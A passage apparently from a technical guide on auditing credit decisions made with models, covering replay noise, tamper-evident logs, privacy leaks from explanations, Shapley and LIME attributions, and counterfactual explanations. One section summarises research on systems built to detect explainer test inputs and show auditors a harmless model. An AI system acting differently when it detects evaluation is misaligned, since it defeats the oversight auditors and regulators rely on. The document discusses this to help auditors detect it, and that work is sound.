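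Suppose someone deletes a sentence from the letter and runs the edited version 30 times. The next table compares possible results with the original 27 declines. The probabilities come from Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare two small sets of counts.

| Declines in 30 runs of the edited letter | Probability of a difference at least this large if the edit did nothing |
|---|---|
| 30 | 24% |
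| 24 | 47% |
| 20 | 5.7% |
| 19 | 3.0% |
| 15 | 0.2% |

By the usual 5% standard, any result from 20 to 30 declines is not significantly different from 27. A fall to 22 would not prove that the sentence mattered, because a difference that large would arise by chance about 18% of the time. A single rerun is even weaker evidence, since the unchanged letter produces "approve" about one time in ten. Mahale would forbid reporting an effect smaller than the measured replay noise. More runs make it possible to detect smaller effects. With 270 declines in 300 runs, the interval would narrow to between 86% and 93%.

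The split between the 27 and the 3 also matters to the applicant. The letter was the same in every run, so nothing in it can explain why some runs ended in approval. The lender acted on one run, and the applicant was to some extent unlucky.

### When the provider retires the model

All of these tests require a model that still runs. Providers regularly retire hosted models, sometimes at short notice. In late 2025, Anthropic's policy was to give customers at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. In November 2025 it also committed to keeping the weights of such models (the numbers fitted in training) for as long as the company exists. Keeping the weights makes later study possible in principle, but it doesn't give a lender or an applicant's lawyer a way to run the model.

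Once the model is gone, nobody outside the provider can measure how much its output varies between replays, try an edited letter or check a prediction about how it behaves. Outsiders can still read the stored reasons but can't test them. Running the letter through a newer model would show only what the newer model does.

The lender should therefore measure how much the model's answer varies when the same input is rerun, and should do this at or near the time of the decision. It should also run the edits a reviewer is likely to ask for then, such as removing the illness or the irregular income, and save any probabilities the provider returns with the answer, since these may be impossible to recover later.

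Rerunning every letter thirty times would be expensive. A lender could rerun only declines, complaints and a random sample of other cases, then use the notice period before the model's retirement to test any cases still in dispute. But a complaint could arrive after the model is retired and still fall within the 25 months that American lenders must keep credit records.

A lender that runs a model with downloadable weights can avoid this deadline by keeping a copy of the weights. It should also keep the serving software and record the hardware, because Thinking Machines Lab warns that its remedy doesn't guarantee identical results across different hardware or software versions.

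### Showing that nobody altered the record

An applicant who disputes a decision may suspect that the lender has altered the file. A cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file, can reveal such changes because in practice changing even one character produces a different code. In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so if anyone alters an old entry, the later hashes no longer match. A digital signature shows who issued an entry, because only the holder of a secret key can produce it.

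*Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (Kareem and Çeliktaş, 2026) describes a prototype log of this kind for credit decisions. Each signed entry covers the inputs, the prediction, its attributions, and the versions of the model and policy. The system combines the hashes of many entries into a tree with a single hash at the top, then signs that hash and links it to the previous top hash. An auditor can confirm that one decision belongs to the tree without downloading the others. The prototype handled about 4,120 entries a second, so speed is unlikely to be an obstacle.

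The design assumes an honest issuer. If the lender records a false reason and signs it, every check will pass. The wrong temperature in Khatchadourian's logs would pass too. A lender that holds the signing key could also rewrite the whole chain and sign it again, unless it had already given the latest hash to an outsider, such as a regulator. The chain also doesn't reveal decisions that the lender never entered.

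A hash also can't replace the material it protects. It can show that the letter has changed, but nobody can use it to recover the original letter or run the model again.

### What the record gives away

A trace complete enough to rerun the decision contains everything the applicant disclosed. The applicant's letter mentions an illness, and the lender can't simply delete that sentence because it needs the original text to test whether the illness affected the recommendation.

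Keeping only the explanations doesn't solve the problem either, because anyone who knows the baseline can tell from the applicant's three attributions that she has a low income, a missed payment and an old account. *Feature Inference Attack on Shapley Values* (Luo, Jiang and Xiao, 2022) shows that attackers can also reconstruct inputs from the attributions of more complex models, including those on commercial machine-learning platforms.

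Explanations can expose people other than the applicant. In *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (2021), Shokri, Strobel and Zick tested whether an attacker could use explanations to tell if a person's data was used to train a model. Being in the training data can itself be sensitive, for example if a lender trained the model only on customers who had fallen behind with repayments. The researchers found that gradient-based attributions, which measure how steeply the output changes with each input, can reveal a significant amount about individual training records. These attributions carry information about how close a case is to the model's decision boundary, and a model often responds differently to cases it was trained on than to new ones.

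Pawelczyk, Lakkaraju and Neel extended the attack to counterfactual explanations in *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Recourse* (2023). They used the distance between a person's data and the nearest version that would have received a favourable decision.

The attacks in these experiments need some access to the model or its outputs, and their success varies with the model and the data. The experiments don't show that one refusal letter exposes a training set, and a hand-written formula has no training records to reveal. But a store of explanation records would give an intruder many predictions and explanations at once, so the lender should guard it as closely as the applications.

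When the lender no longer has a reason to keep the letter, it can delete the text and keep the counts from its reruns, although outsiders will then be unable to repeat the reruns. It can also keep the tamper-evident log if the log contains only hashes. A hash can still reveal simple data. Three yes-or-no features, for example, have only eight combinations, so anyone could hash all eight and see which one matches the applicant's entry. Adding a long random number to the data before hashing prevents this, provided the lender stores the number separately and deletes it along with the data.

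## Feature attributions: computing, storing and checking them

The attributions in the applicant's record (−30 for income, −30 for the missed payment and 0 for the account) are Shapley values. Lloyd Shapley published the method in 1953 as a way to divide a game's winnings among players who had earned them together. Lundberg and Lee adapted it to machine learning in 2017 as SHAP, which is now the most widely used attribution method. In SHAP, the players are the features, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output for the applicant and its output for the baseline.

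### How Shapley values divide the difference

The calculation starts from the baseline and replaces its feature values with the applicant's, one feature at a time. Each replacement changes the score, and the feature just replaced gets the credit for that change. Because the size of the change can depend on which features came earlier, the calculation goes through every possible order and takes the average. In symbols, the value of feature i is

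φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that excludes i. The term v(S) is the model's output when the features in S have the applicant's values and all others have the baseline's, so the last bracket is the change in output from adding i to S. |S| is the number of features in S, and n! is n × (n − 1) × … × 1. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

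The baseline that meets all three conditions scores 100. If income is changed first, the score drops to 60, because a low income also loses the 20 points from the term 20HP. If the payment record is changed first, the score is already 60, and the low income lowers it to 40. Income comes before the payment record in half of the six orders, so its value is the average of −40 and −20, which is −30. The missed payment gets −30 by the same calculation. The account gets 0 because both people have an old one.

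Now take as the baseline someone with a higher income, a missed payment and a new account, who scores 50.

| Feature | Against H = 1, P = 1, L = 1 | Against H = 1, P = 0, L = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Income (H) | −30 | −20 |
| Missed payment (P) | −30 | 0 |
| Account age (L) | 0 | +10 |
| Sum | −60 | −10 |
| Baseline score plus sum | 40 | 40 |

Both columns are correct, and both add up to the applicant's score. But the missed payment is a joint top reason in the first and counts for nothing in the second, because the second baseline also includes a missed payment.

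### The baseline sets the question

Defenders of Shapley values say that the values explain exactly the comparison set by the baseline. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) accordingly treats the baseline as part of what the calculation is meant to measure, rather than as a technical setting. This defence works for the loan. One column explains why the applicant scored 60 points less than someone who meets every condition, and the other explains why she scored 10 points less than someone with a better income and a newer account.

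To explain to the applicant why the lender refused her, the baseline should be someone the lender would approve. The person who scores 50 is a poor baseline because the lender would have refused that person too. The explanation also depends on which approved profile is used. Two profiles in the loan table score exactly 60. Compared with the one who has a higher income and a missed payment, the applicant's only reason for refusal is her income, at −20. Compared with the one who has a low income and no missed payments, her only reason is the missed payment, also at −20.

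In realistic models, changing the comparison group can also change which feature contributes most to a score, even when the model and applicant stay the same. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, simulated an applicant who had recently fallen seriously behind on a debt and was using 53% of her available credit. Her late payments contributed most to her worse score when she was compared with a broad sample of people who had only just passed. Her credit use contributed most when she was compared with those passing applicants whose payment histories were closer to hers, who used 27% of their available credit on average.

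A Shapley value also doesn't measure how much the applicant would gain by improving one feature. Her income has a Shapley value of −30 against the perfect baseline, but a higher income alone would gain her only 20 points, because she would still have missed a payment. To learn which changes would flip the decision, she needs a counterfactual explanation.

### Two other methods, and why methods disagree

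LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, approximates a model's behavior around one case with a linear formula. It makes many altered versions of the case, runs the model on them, and fits the formula to the results, giving more weight to versions that resemble the original. It reports the formula's coefficients as the attributions.

For the loan, the software can run all eight combinations. With equal weights, the applicant loses 30 points for her income and 30 for her missed payment, and gains 10 for her old account. If each changed feature divides a version's weight by four, both losses shrink to 24 points, and they approach 20 as the neighbourhood narrows. The width of the neighbourhood therefore matters about as much as the baseline does for Shapley values. In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022)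 warn against using LIME for credit refusals when the refused applicant and the approved reference are far apart, because a straight line fitted near one of them may be badly wrong at the other.

Integrated gradients, a method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan published in 2017, follows a straight line from the baseline b to the applicant x and averages how steeply the output f responds to each feature along the way:

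IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (b + t(x − b)) dt

As t runs from 0 to 1, all features change together. If H and P could take values between 0 and 1, the slope for income would be 20 + 20P, which falls from 40 at the perfect baseline to 20 at the applicant. The average slope is 30 and H falls by 1, so income again gets −30. The method needs access to the model's internals and an output that changes smoothly. There are no useful slopes in decision trees, which sort cases through yes-or-no splits, or in a rule whose output jumps at an income of 40,000.

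In this example, LIME with equal weights gives the account 10 points, while the other two methods give it none. Krishna, Han and colleagues studied such conflicts in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2024). They interviewed 25 data scientists, most of whom had encountered such conflicts at work, and compared six attribution methods on four datasets. For each pair of methods, they checked how many of the top features matched and whether these had the same rank and sign. The methods often disagreed, and practitioners tended to choose between them by rules of thumb, such as trusting the method they knew best.

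The methods measure different things, so they can disagree even when each is calculated correctly. "Feature attribution" is therefore too vague an entry for a record. An organisation could try several methods, file the most flattering result and still truthfully say that it had followed an established technique. Kareem and Çeliktaş raise this worry about explainers that an organisation picks after the decision. A lender can address it by fixing the method and the baseline in a dated policy before it decides any cases.

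### Features that move together

Suppose another lender gives 20 points for an income of at least 40,000 and ignores everything else. In its data, half of all customers have such an income, and all of them also have a permanent job. An applicant with neither scores 0, while the average is 10. How should the software divide this difference of −10 between income and job?

*Interventional* Shapley values fill in the missing features independently of the known ones. They give −10 to income and 0 to the job, because changing the job never changes the score. *Observational* Shapley values fill in the missing features with values that usually occur with the known ones. They give −5 each to income and the job, because learning that someone has no permanent job reveals that their income is low.

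For tree models, the SHAP software offers a version of each approach. The interventional version uses a set of background customers. The other follows the splits in the trees and weights each branch by the number of training cases that went down it, which roughly imitates the observational approach. Which version runs can depend on whether the user supplied background data, so the label "SHAP for trees" does not identify the calculation.

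The American rule requires a refusal to name factors that were actually scored. This lender never scored the job, so the rule favours the interventional version here. The drawback is that the software runs the model on people who don't exist, such as someone with a high income and no permanent job. Sudjianto and Burakov avoid the worst of these combinations by treating a card's balance, limit and share of the limit in use as a single block, since replacing one without the others would create an impossible account.

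### Sampling error

Three yes-or-no features have eight combinations, but thirty have more than a billion, so software usually estimates Shapley values from a sample of combinations. It often samples the baseline too, using some past customers to represent the whole population. Because of this sampling, two runs on the same applicant can produce different attributions.

Hwang and colleagues measured how much explanations change when the background customers are redrawn. They kept each trained model fixed and computed every explanation five times, each time with a fresh draw of 100 background customers, the number commonly used in the SHAP software's tutorials. On Give Me Some Credit, a public dataset of borrowers, they explained a neural network's predictions for 9,000 people. Between two runs for the same person, the top feature differed 42.9% of the time. On two smaller datasets, the usual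 top feature ranked first in 96% to 97% of runs.

Measuring the overall distance between two sets of attributions, a common way to compare runs, would have missed this. The distance stayed below the researchers' threshold for instability because the attributions shifted only slightly. But when several features have similar attributions, a slight shift can reorder them, and a refusal letter reports that order. Even confident predictions sometimes had unstable explanations.

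Choosing background customers to mirror the full dataset helped somewhat, but the top feature still differed in 32.0% of comparisons. Summarising the customers as a few typical profiles made the runs agree with each other, but often not with the full-data result. For a decision tree, the top three features differed from that result by more than the researchers' threshold in 89% of comparisons, against 6% with randomly drawn customers. Attributions that agree across runs may therefore all differ from the full-data result in the same way.

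One set of 9,000 explanations took about 24 hours on a single graphics processor, or roughly ten seconds per person. At that rate, a lender could measure the spread across five runs for one refusal in less than a minute.

### What retraining does to the ranking

Attributions can also change when developers retrain the same kind of model on the same data. Training is partly random, so if two features carry nearly the same information, one model may rely on the first and the next model on the second.

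*A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) compared 190 pairs of training runs for models that predict how companies ship goods. It measured each feature's overall importance rather than its importance in single decisions. For two kinds of model built from many decision trees, the lists of the five most important features had an average overlap of 0.80 and 0.76, where 1 means identical lists. The average was 0.38 for a basic neural network and 0.44 between different kinds of model.

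Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, argue that when correlated features lead equally good models to rank two features in opposite orders, a ranking can't be true to each model, stay the same after retraining and avoid ties all at once. They found unstable rankings in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed. They propose averaging the attributions of at least 25 models and reporting ties where the order is unclear. *RoSHAP* (2026) similarly estimates a distribution of attributions and favours features that are both strong and stable.

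Averaging is useful to a researcher who wants to know which features matter in general. It is less useful to the loan applicant, because her refusal came from one particular model, and the average over 25 others may not describe any of them. If the ranking changes after retraining because the new model works differently, her record is not wrong. The lender should still know about the change, since two people with identical applications could receive different reasons in March and in June.

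*Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) proposes a way to compare the stability of attribution methods. SHAP scored higher than the alternatives in its tests on decision trees and logistic regression. This is a reason to choose SHAP only if its values also measure what the explanation is meant to show.

### Weight on a feature that could not have mattered

*On the Failings of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) argues that Shapley values can misrepresent which features matter to a decision. It defines a feature as relevant if it appears in some minimal set of feature values that guarantees the decision, whatever values the other features take. Huang and Marques-Silva searched small functions with yes-or-no inputs and found cases in which an irrelevant feature gets a nonzero Shapley value, and even cases in which it outranks a relevant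 one.

In the loan example, the lender approves anyone who meets at least two of the three conditions, so the applicant's low income and missed payment together guarantee a refusal. No minimal guarantee includes her old account, so the account is irrelevant. Suppose the output is 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, and the baseline is all eight profiles in equal numbers, half of which the lender approves. The Shapley values are then −1/3 for income, −1/3 for the missed payment and +1/6 for the account. They add up to −1/2, which is the output for this applicant (0) minus the baseline average (1/2). The irrelevant account gets half as much weight as each of the two features that guaranteed the refusal.

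The defence from the baseline also applies here. Among these eight profiles, an old account raises the share of approvals from one half to three quarters, so it counts in the applicant's favour and +1/6 is a correct attribution. The two definitions of importance give different results in this case, and a reader who takes "+1/6" to mean that the account played some part in the refusal has misread it. A lender can prevent that misreading by leaving favourable features out of the stated reasons.

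### What attributions can't reveal about nearby cases

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, PNAS, 2024) proves a broader limit on methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference from the baseline. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of parts, the model's attributions are the sums of the parts' attributions. The theorem also assumes that the model comes from a rich family, such as neural networks, in which a model's behaviour near the applicant can change without changing much elsewhere.

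Under these assumptions, attributions can be no better than random guessing for inferring how the model behaves near the applicant. For example, someone might use them to judge whether slightly more income would raise her score. In the worst case, a rule that correctly flags 80% of the models where more income would raise her score must also wrongly flag at least 80% of the models where it wouldn't.

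The loan example shows why. Suppose the applicant earns 31,000 and the baseline income is 50,000. An extra 2,000 would earn her no points, because the lender awards them all at 40,000. A second lender could award the same points gradually between 31,000 and 50,000, so that every extra 1,000 helped. Income would get an attribution of −30 with either lender, because the calculation runs the formula only at 31,000 and 50,000.

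The theorem doesn't apply to simple families of models, such as weighted sums, where the attributions do determine the model's behaviour. It also doesn't cover methods that lack one of the two properties, such as plain gradients, although this doesn't guarantee that those methods will succeed. Most importantly, it doesn't limit direct tests. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the exact question and then running the model on the cases that would answer it. For example, running the model with an income of 33,000 shows what it would have done at that income. Caraker and colleagues wrongly describe the theorem as showing that completeness and linearity can't coexist, since Shapley values have both.

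### Models built to fool the explainer

SHAP and LIME both test a model on artificial cases, and a dishonest developer can exploit that. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues demonstrated how in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020). They built a system with a biased model, a harmless model, and a detector that distinguishes real records from the artificial ones that explainers generate. The system gave real people the biased model's decision and sent most of the explainer's test cases to the harmless model.

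The researchers tested the attack on three datasets about criminal justice, crime rates and credit. In the criminal justice data, the biased model predicted reoffending from race alone, while the harmless one used made-up features. LIME then ranked a made-up feature first instead of race. SHAP was harder to fool, but the attack often worked on it too.

*Fooling SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2023) later showed that a similar deception is possible without changing the model, by picking background records that make a sensitive feature look less important than it is. This can take little skill, because in the loan example, choosing a baseline with a missed payment removes the missed payment from the list of reasons.

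Under the attack on the model, the attributions describe how the system treats artificial cases rather than the real applicant. Unlike the disagreement over relevance, this can't be excused as answering a different question. An auditor who suspects such an attack should compare real applicants who differ in the sensitive feature but are otherwise alike, and should draw the background records independently of the lender.

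### Attributions for the words of a letter

The language model's recommendation depends on a letter, which has no H, P or L, so the software treats each word or sentence as a feature and its absence as the baseline. It removes some of the text, measures how the probability of "decline" changes, and puts the results into the formulas above.

Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, did this for five of the decision models that return probabilities instead of text. The simplest approach, deleting one word at a time, fails when two passages each suffice for the decision. If either the irregular income or the illness alone would make the model decline, deleting just one of those sentences changes nothing, so both get zero. Shapley values also account for the effect of deleting both sentences together, and give each sentence half of it.

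Probabilities close to 1 can also make a feature's effect hard to see. In Delaunay's example, a hospital note contains two warning signs, and removing one lowers the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943. The drop is much easier to see in log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of an outcome's probability to the probability of its opposite), which fall from 4.5 to 2.8. To test the two scales, Delaunay planted rules of the form "choose this option if either of these words appears". Attributions based on log-odds recovered the link between the two words in 89% to 100% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 57% to 82% for those based on probabilities.

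Someone also has to decide what "absent" means. Deleting a word may leave a broken sentence, while replacing it with a placeholder introduces a symbol that may never have appeared in the model's training data. The two choices give different attribution scores, so the record should include which one was used.

An explanation of this kind took 512 runs. These took 1.3 to 3.2 seconds on the faster decision models, but between 4 and 41 minutes on a model that writes out an answer each time. If the lender's model returns a recommendation without a probability, the lender would have to repeat each run to estimate the probability. At 30 repeats, a single letter would need 15,360 runs. Treating whole sentences as features greatly reduces the number of runs, since a letter with five sentences has only 32 combinations.

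### What to store beside the numbers

The attributions themselves take up three numbers in the loan record. The entries that give them meaning take up more.

| Entry | In the loan record | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Output explained | Score, in points | The score, the decision and the log-odds have different attributions |
| Baseline | H = 1, P = 1, L = 1; score 100 | It sets the question |
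| Reason for the baseline | Lender's policy, with its date | It shows that nobody picked the baseline to suit the case |
| Method and variant | Shapley values against one fixed profile | Observational values would differ if features are correlated |
| Features and groups | Three, ungrouped | Grouping changes how the software divides the credit |
| Sampling | None; all 8 combinations | Otherwise: seed, number of combinations, background records |
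| Software and version | Lender's own script, version number | Default settings change |
| Check of the sum | 100 − 30 − 30 + 0 = 40 | It exposes copying errors and mismatched models |
| Spread over repeated runs | 0 | It shows whether the order of the reasons is reliable |

The choice of output can change the results even when the model and the customers stay the same. Sudjianto and Burakov give an example in which a model's log-odds are equally likely to be 0 or 4. The average of the log-odds is 2, but averaging the two probabilities and converting the result back to log-odds gives 1.05.

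Storing the seed alone may not be enough to reproduce a run. Hwang and colleagues report that, for one common SHAP estimator, the seed they could set did not control all the random choices. The lender should therefore keep the background records that the software drew, or a secure copy of the dataset with a list of the rows it drew. These records describe other customers, so the lender has to protect them like any other personal data.

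Checking the sum takes little work and catches some faults. When Hwang and colleagues added up attributions from separate runs for the same neural network, the reconstructed outputs differed by up to 0.216 on a scale from 0 to 1, a sign that the runs had not explained exactly the same output. But passing the check proves little, because both columns of the loan table pass it and some estimators force the sum to be correct however poor the sample is.

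### From attributions to the reasons in a refusal letter

Nair and colleagues at Wells Fargo described how a lender can turn Shapley values into the reasons that American law requires. The lender picks an approved reference profile and calculates the difference in log-odds of default between the refused applicant and that profile. It divides this difference among the features, adds up the shares of related features, such as several measures of credit history, and names the groups that hurt the applicant most. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) gives a limit of four reasons per notice. The numbers stay in the file because the lender doesn't have to tell the applicant how much each factor counted.

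Nair and colleagues leave the choice of reference open. They note that the best possible values are commonly used, and suggest the median or the nearest point at which the model would approve. For the loan, using the best possible profile gives two reasons, "income below 40,000" and "missed payment in the last year". Using a single profile at the pass mark of 60 gives only one of them. Averaging over both profiles with that score attributes −10 to each reason, so both appear again.

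Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue for a reference close to the passing score. The applicant wants to know where she fell short of approval, and the official commentary on the American rules lists comparison with people at or slightly above that score as one acceptable method. This comparison seems right for a refusal, provided the lender averages over enough people that the reasons don't depend on any one of them.

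Shanklin and colleagues also show that splitting shared effects evenly can hide the most useful reason. In their example, a short credit history and heavy use of credit together add 4 to the log-odds of default, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley values for the short history and the heavy use of credit are 2 each, so a notice with room for two reasons lists the late payments and the inquiries. Yet correcting either the history or the use of credit would remove the full 4. If the lender had the wrong figure for the applicant's use of credit, the notice would give her no reason to check it.

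Ranking features by the effect of changing each one alone isn't a safe replacement. Suppose a model adds a penalty if either of two problems is present. When both are present, fixing one leaves the penalty in place, so neither would count as a reason. A lender can store both rankings and have someone review the cases where they differ.

### Checking attributions by deletion

A deletion test checks whether the top-ranked features drive the output. The tester replaces them with their baseline values, or deletes them if they are words, and runs the model again. If the attributions are good, the output should change much more than it does after replacing the same number of randomly chosen features.

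In the loan example, the top two features measured against the perfect baseline are income and the missed payment. Replacing both raises the score from 40 to 100, while replacing either one together with the account raises it only to 60, so the attributions pass the test. The attributions measured against the person who scores 50 also pass. Replacing income adds 20 points, and replacing the missed payment adds nothing because that person has missed one too. Passing confirms that the attributions fit their baseline, but not that the lender chose the right baseline.

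Delaunay ran deletion tests on 100 texts with the smallest of the decision models. Deleting the words that a standard SHAP estimator ranked highest lowered the probability of the model's answer on sentence pairs by 0.66 on average, compared with 0.20 for deleting words in random order. On the hospital notes, the drops were 0.45 and 0.06. Replacing words with a placeholder instead of deleting them gave drops of 0.58 and 0.30 on the sentence pairs. The larger drop for random words suggests that the placeholder itself disturbed the model. Without the random comparison, a tester might have credited the attributions with the effect of that disturbance.

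A reverse version keeps only the top features and checks how much of the output remains. Shanklin and colleagues prove that the two versions can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Their credit example, in which the four factors together add 9.5 to the log-odds, is enough to show this.

| Reasons named in the notice | Drop when these are replaced | Loss when only these are kept |
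|---|---|---|
| Late payments, credit inquiries | 5.5 | 4 |
| Short history, late payments | 7 | 6.5 |

The second notice does better on the first test, because replacing the short history also cancels the effect it shares with heavy use of credit. The first notice does better on the reverse test, because a short history adds nothing on its own. The drop after replacement is more relevant to an applicant who wants to know what to correct. An auditor who wants to know whether the stated reasons would have been enough to produce the refusal should keep only those reasons and run the model again.

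## Counterfactual explanations: what would have changed the decision

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed counterfactual explanations for people who can't see inside the model. In the paper's example, a lender tells a rejected applicant who earns £30,000 a year that an income of £45,000 would have been enough to get the loan. This can help the applicant understand the refusal, contest it if the income figure is wrong, or decide what to change before applying again.

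The table of all eight cases already shows what would have changed the invented lender's decision. Changing either H or P alone raises the applicant's score from 40 to 60, which is enough for approval. Changing both raises it to 100.

### Searching for the nearest approval

Most models have too many possible inputs to list, so software has to search. Wachter and colleagues start from the applicant's record x and look for a changed record x′ that makes this sum as small as possible:

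λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f is the model's output, y′ is the output the applicant wants, and d is the distance between the two records. The first term penalises records whose output is far from y′, and the second penalises large changes. The software raises the weight λ and searches again until the output is close enough to y′. The mathematics resembles that of training a neural network, except that the search adjusts one record instead of the model.

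The search can get stuck at an answer that is better than those close to it but worse than one further away. Wachter and colleagues therefore run it from several random starting points and keep the best result.

Aiming for an exact output can also lead the search to make larger changes than necessary. If a model approves everyone with an output above 0.5, the applicant doesn't need an output of 1. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, use a penalty that disappears once the output is safely past the threshold, so larger changes can't reduce it further.

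### The distance measure can change the answer

To find the nearest record, the software has to compare changes of different kinds, such as 9,000 more income and one missed payment fewer. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by how much the feature typically varies, then adding up the results:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, which is the median distance between people's values in the data and the median value. Adding absolute differences rather than squared ones tends to leave most features unchanged, which keeps the explanation short.

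They tested both measures on a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score, looking for changes that would give each student an average prediction. With squared differences and no scaling, one student's grade average would have had to rise from 2.7 to an impossible 8.4, and another's would have had to fall from 3.7 to −1.6. With the scaled measure, both students kept their grade averages and only their exam scores changed.

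A counterfactual can be close to the original input and still describe an impossible case. Researchers use almost the same search that finds counterfactuals to create adversarial images, in which changes too small for people to notice make a model mislabel a picture.

Even a sensible distance measure leaves choices that can change which explanation is nearest. Suppose the applicant earns 31,000, which is 9,000 too little. If most customers have missed no payment, the MAD for missed payments is zero and the software can't divide by it. Mothilal and colleagues count any change of category as 1, so treating missed payments as a category gives that change a distance of 1. If the MAD for income is 12,000, the extra income has a distance of 9,000 / 12,000 = 0.75 and is nearer. If the same applicant applies to a lender whose customers have more similar incomes, with a MAD of 6,000, the same formula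 gives 1.5 and the missed payment is nearer.

In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan object that such scales reflect the lender's data, not how hard a change would be for a particular applicant. Their objection seems right, and better statistics won't resolve it, because one applicant may gain an extra 9,000 in income through a routine promotion while another is too ill to earn it.

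### Why a feature with zero attribution can flip the decision

In the loan example, one of the two attribution records gave the applicant's missed payment a value of zero because the baseline applicant had also missed one. Yet removing the missed payment would get her approved. Both results are correct, because that attribution compares her with another applicant, while the counterfactual changes one entry in her own record and checks whether her score reaches 60.

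The opposite mismatch can also occur. Mothilal and colleagues point out that changing the most important feature may not be enough to flip a decision. If the lender required 65 points, income would keep its attribution of −30 against the perfect baseline, but a higher income alone would leave her at 60 points, so the lender would still refuse her.

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan similarly distinguish the principal reasons in American refusal notices, which usually justify a decision, from counterfactuals, which guide the applicant's next step. A lender that wants to provide both justification and guidance has to store an attribution and a counterfactual.

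### Which changes to allow, and how many answers to keep

Researchers call a set of changes that would lead to a better decision *recourse*. It is of little use if the person can't make the changes. *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2021) credits a 2019 paper by Ustun, Spangher and Liu with introducing "actionable" recourse for linear classifiers, which add up weighted features. The 2019 paper also showed that recourse can be harder for some groups than for others.

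Someone has to specify which features the software may change and within what limits. DiCE, the method of Mothilal and colleagues, accepts a list of changeable features, a permitted range for each and a weight for how hard each is to change. If the limits are tight, the search may find no answer. For example, if the lender allowed changes only to the applicant's account, which is already old enough, the search would find nothing, and the record should include that result.

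The loan also shows that a true counterfactual may not yet be usable advice, because the applicant can't undo a missed payment. If she missed it in March and pays on time from then on, P becomes 1 the following March. Although "if you had missed no payment" explains the refusal, the advice she can act on is "apply again after next March."

Since one answer may not suit the person, DiCE looks for several at once. It rewards sets of answers that lie near the original record but far from one another. For two answers a distance D apart, the diversity term is

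1 − [1 / (1 + D)]²

Two identical answers get a diversity score of 0. If D is the number of features in which two answers differ, then D is 2 for "higher income" and "no missed payment", and their score is 8/9, or about 0.89. The operator sets how much weight diversity gets relative to closeness.

### What to store and how to check it

"A higher income would have helped" is not enough for an investigator to check. The record should contain:

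- **The complete changed input and its output**, such as H = 1, P = 0, L = 1 and a score of 60.
- **The model version and the threshold**, because the answer holds only for that combination.
- **The distance measure and its scales**, including the data from which the lender calculated them.
- **The constraints**, meaning the features that the search could change, their limits, and who set them.
- **The search method, its starting points and its seed.**
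- **Every answer the search found**, with a note of which ones the applicant saw and why.
- **The date**, and how long the lender will honour the answer, if at all.

Wachter and colleagues note that an operator must either calculate counterfactuals when it makes the decision or archive the model so it can calculate them later. The signed packets that Kareem and Çeliktaş propose for credit decisions include a counterfactual text stating what the model would have done if a protected characteristic, such as the applicant's sex, had been different. This helps an investigator look for discrimination but doesn't show the applicant how to get a different decision.

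An auditor can check a counterfactual explanation by making the stated changes to the input, rerunning the stored model and seeing whether the decision flips. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* scores explanations by the share of cases in which the stated changes reverse the decision. Its system for matching patients to clinical trials should score 100% on its formal version of the rules, because a solver (software that finds values satisfying logical conditions) calculates the fewest changes that reverse the outcome. The advice could still be wrong for the actual trial and patient, because a language model translates the trial rules and patient records into the formal version and may make mistakes.

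### The lender chooses which answer to show

Either of the two changes alone would raise the applicant's score to 60, and the formula gives no reason to prefer one. If the lender mentions only her income, she won't know that the missed payment mattered. The bank may have recorded it by mistake, in which case she could have had the entry corrected within a week.

*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes sufficient reasons, which always exist but can be numerous, from necessary reasons, which are concise but may not exist. In the ordinary sense of those words, a higher income and a clean payment record are each sufficient for approval here, but neither is necessary.

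A lender can use this freedom for its own benefit. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan describe a borrower who is told how to qualify for a loan, but not that these changes would only qualify them for one with a high interest rate. The lender chooses which rate to base the explanation on, and may choose the most profitable one.

The search can also draw attention away from discrimination. Because it favours changes that are easy to make, it may return a higher income as the change a refused applicant needed, even when the decision depended largely on race. In the law school example, some of the nearest counterfactuals for the Black students changed their race to white, which showed that the network's predictions depended on race. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant. They recommend statistical analysis of many decisions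 to find systematic bias.

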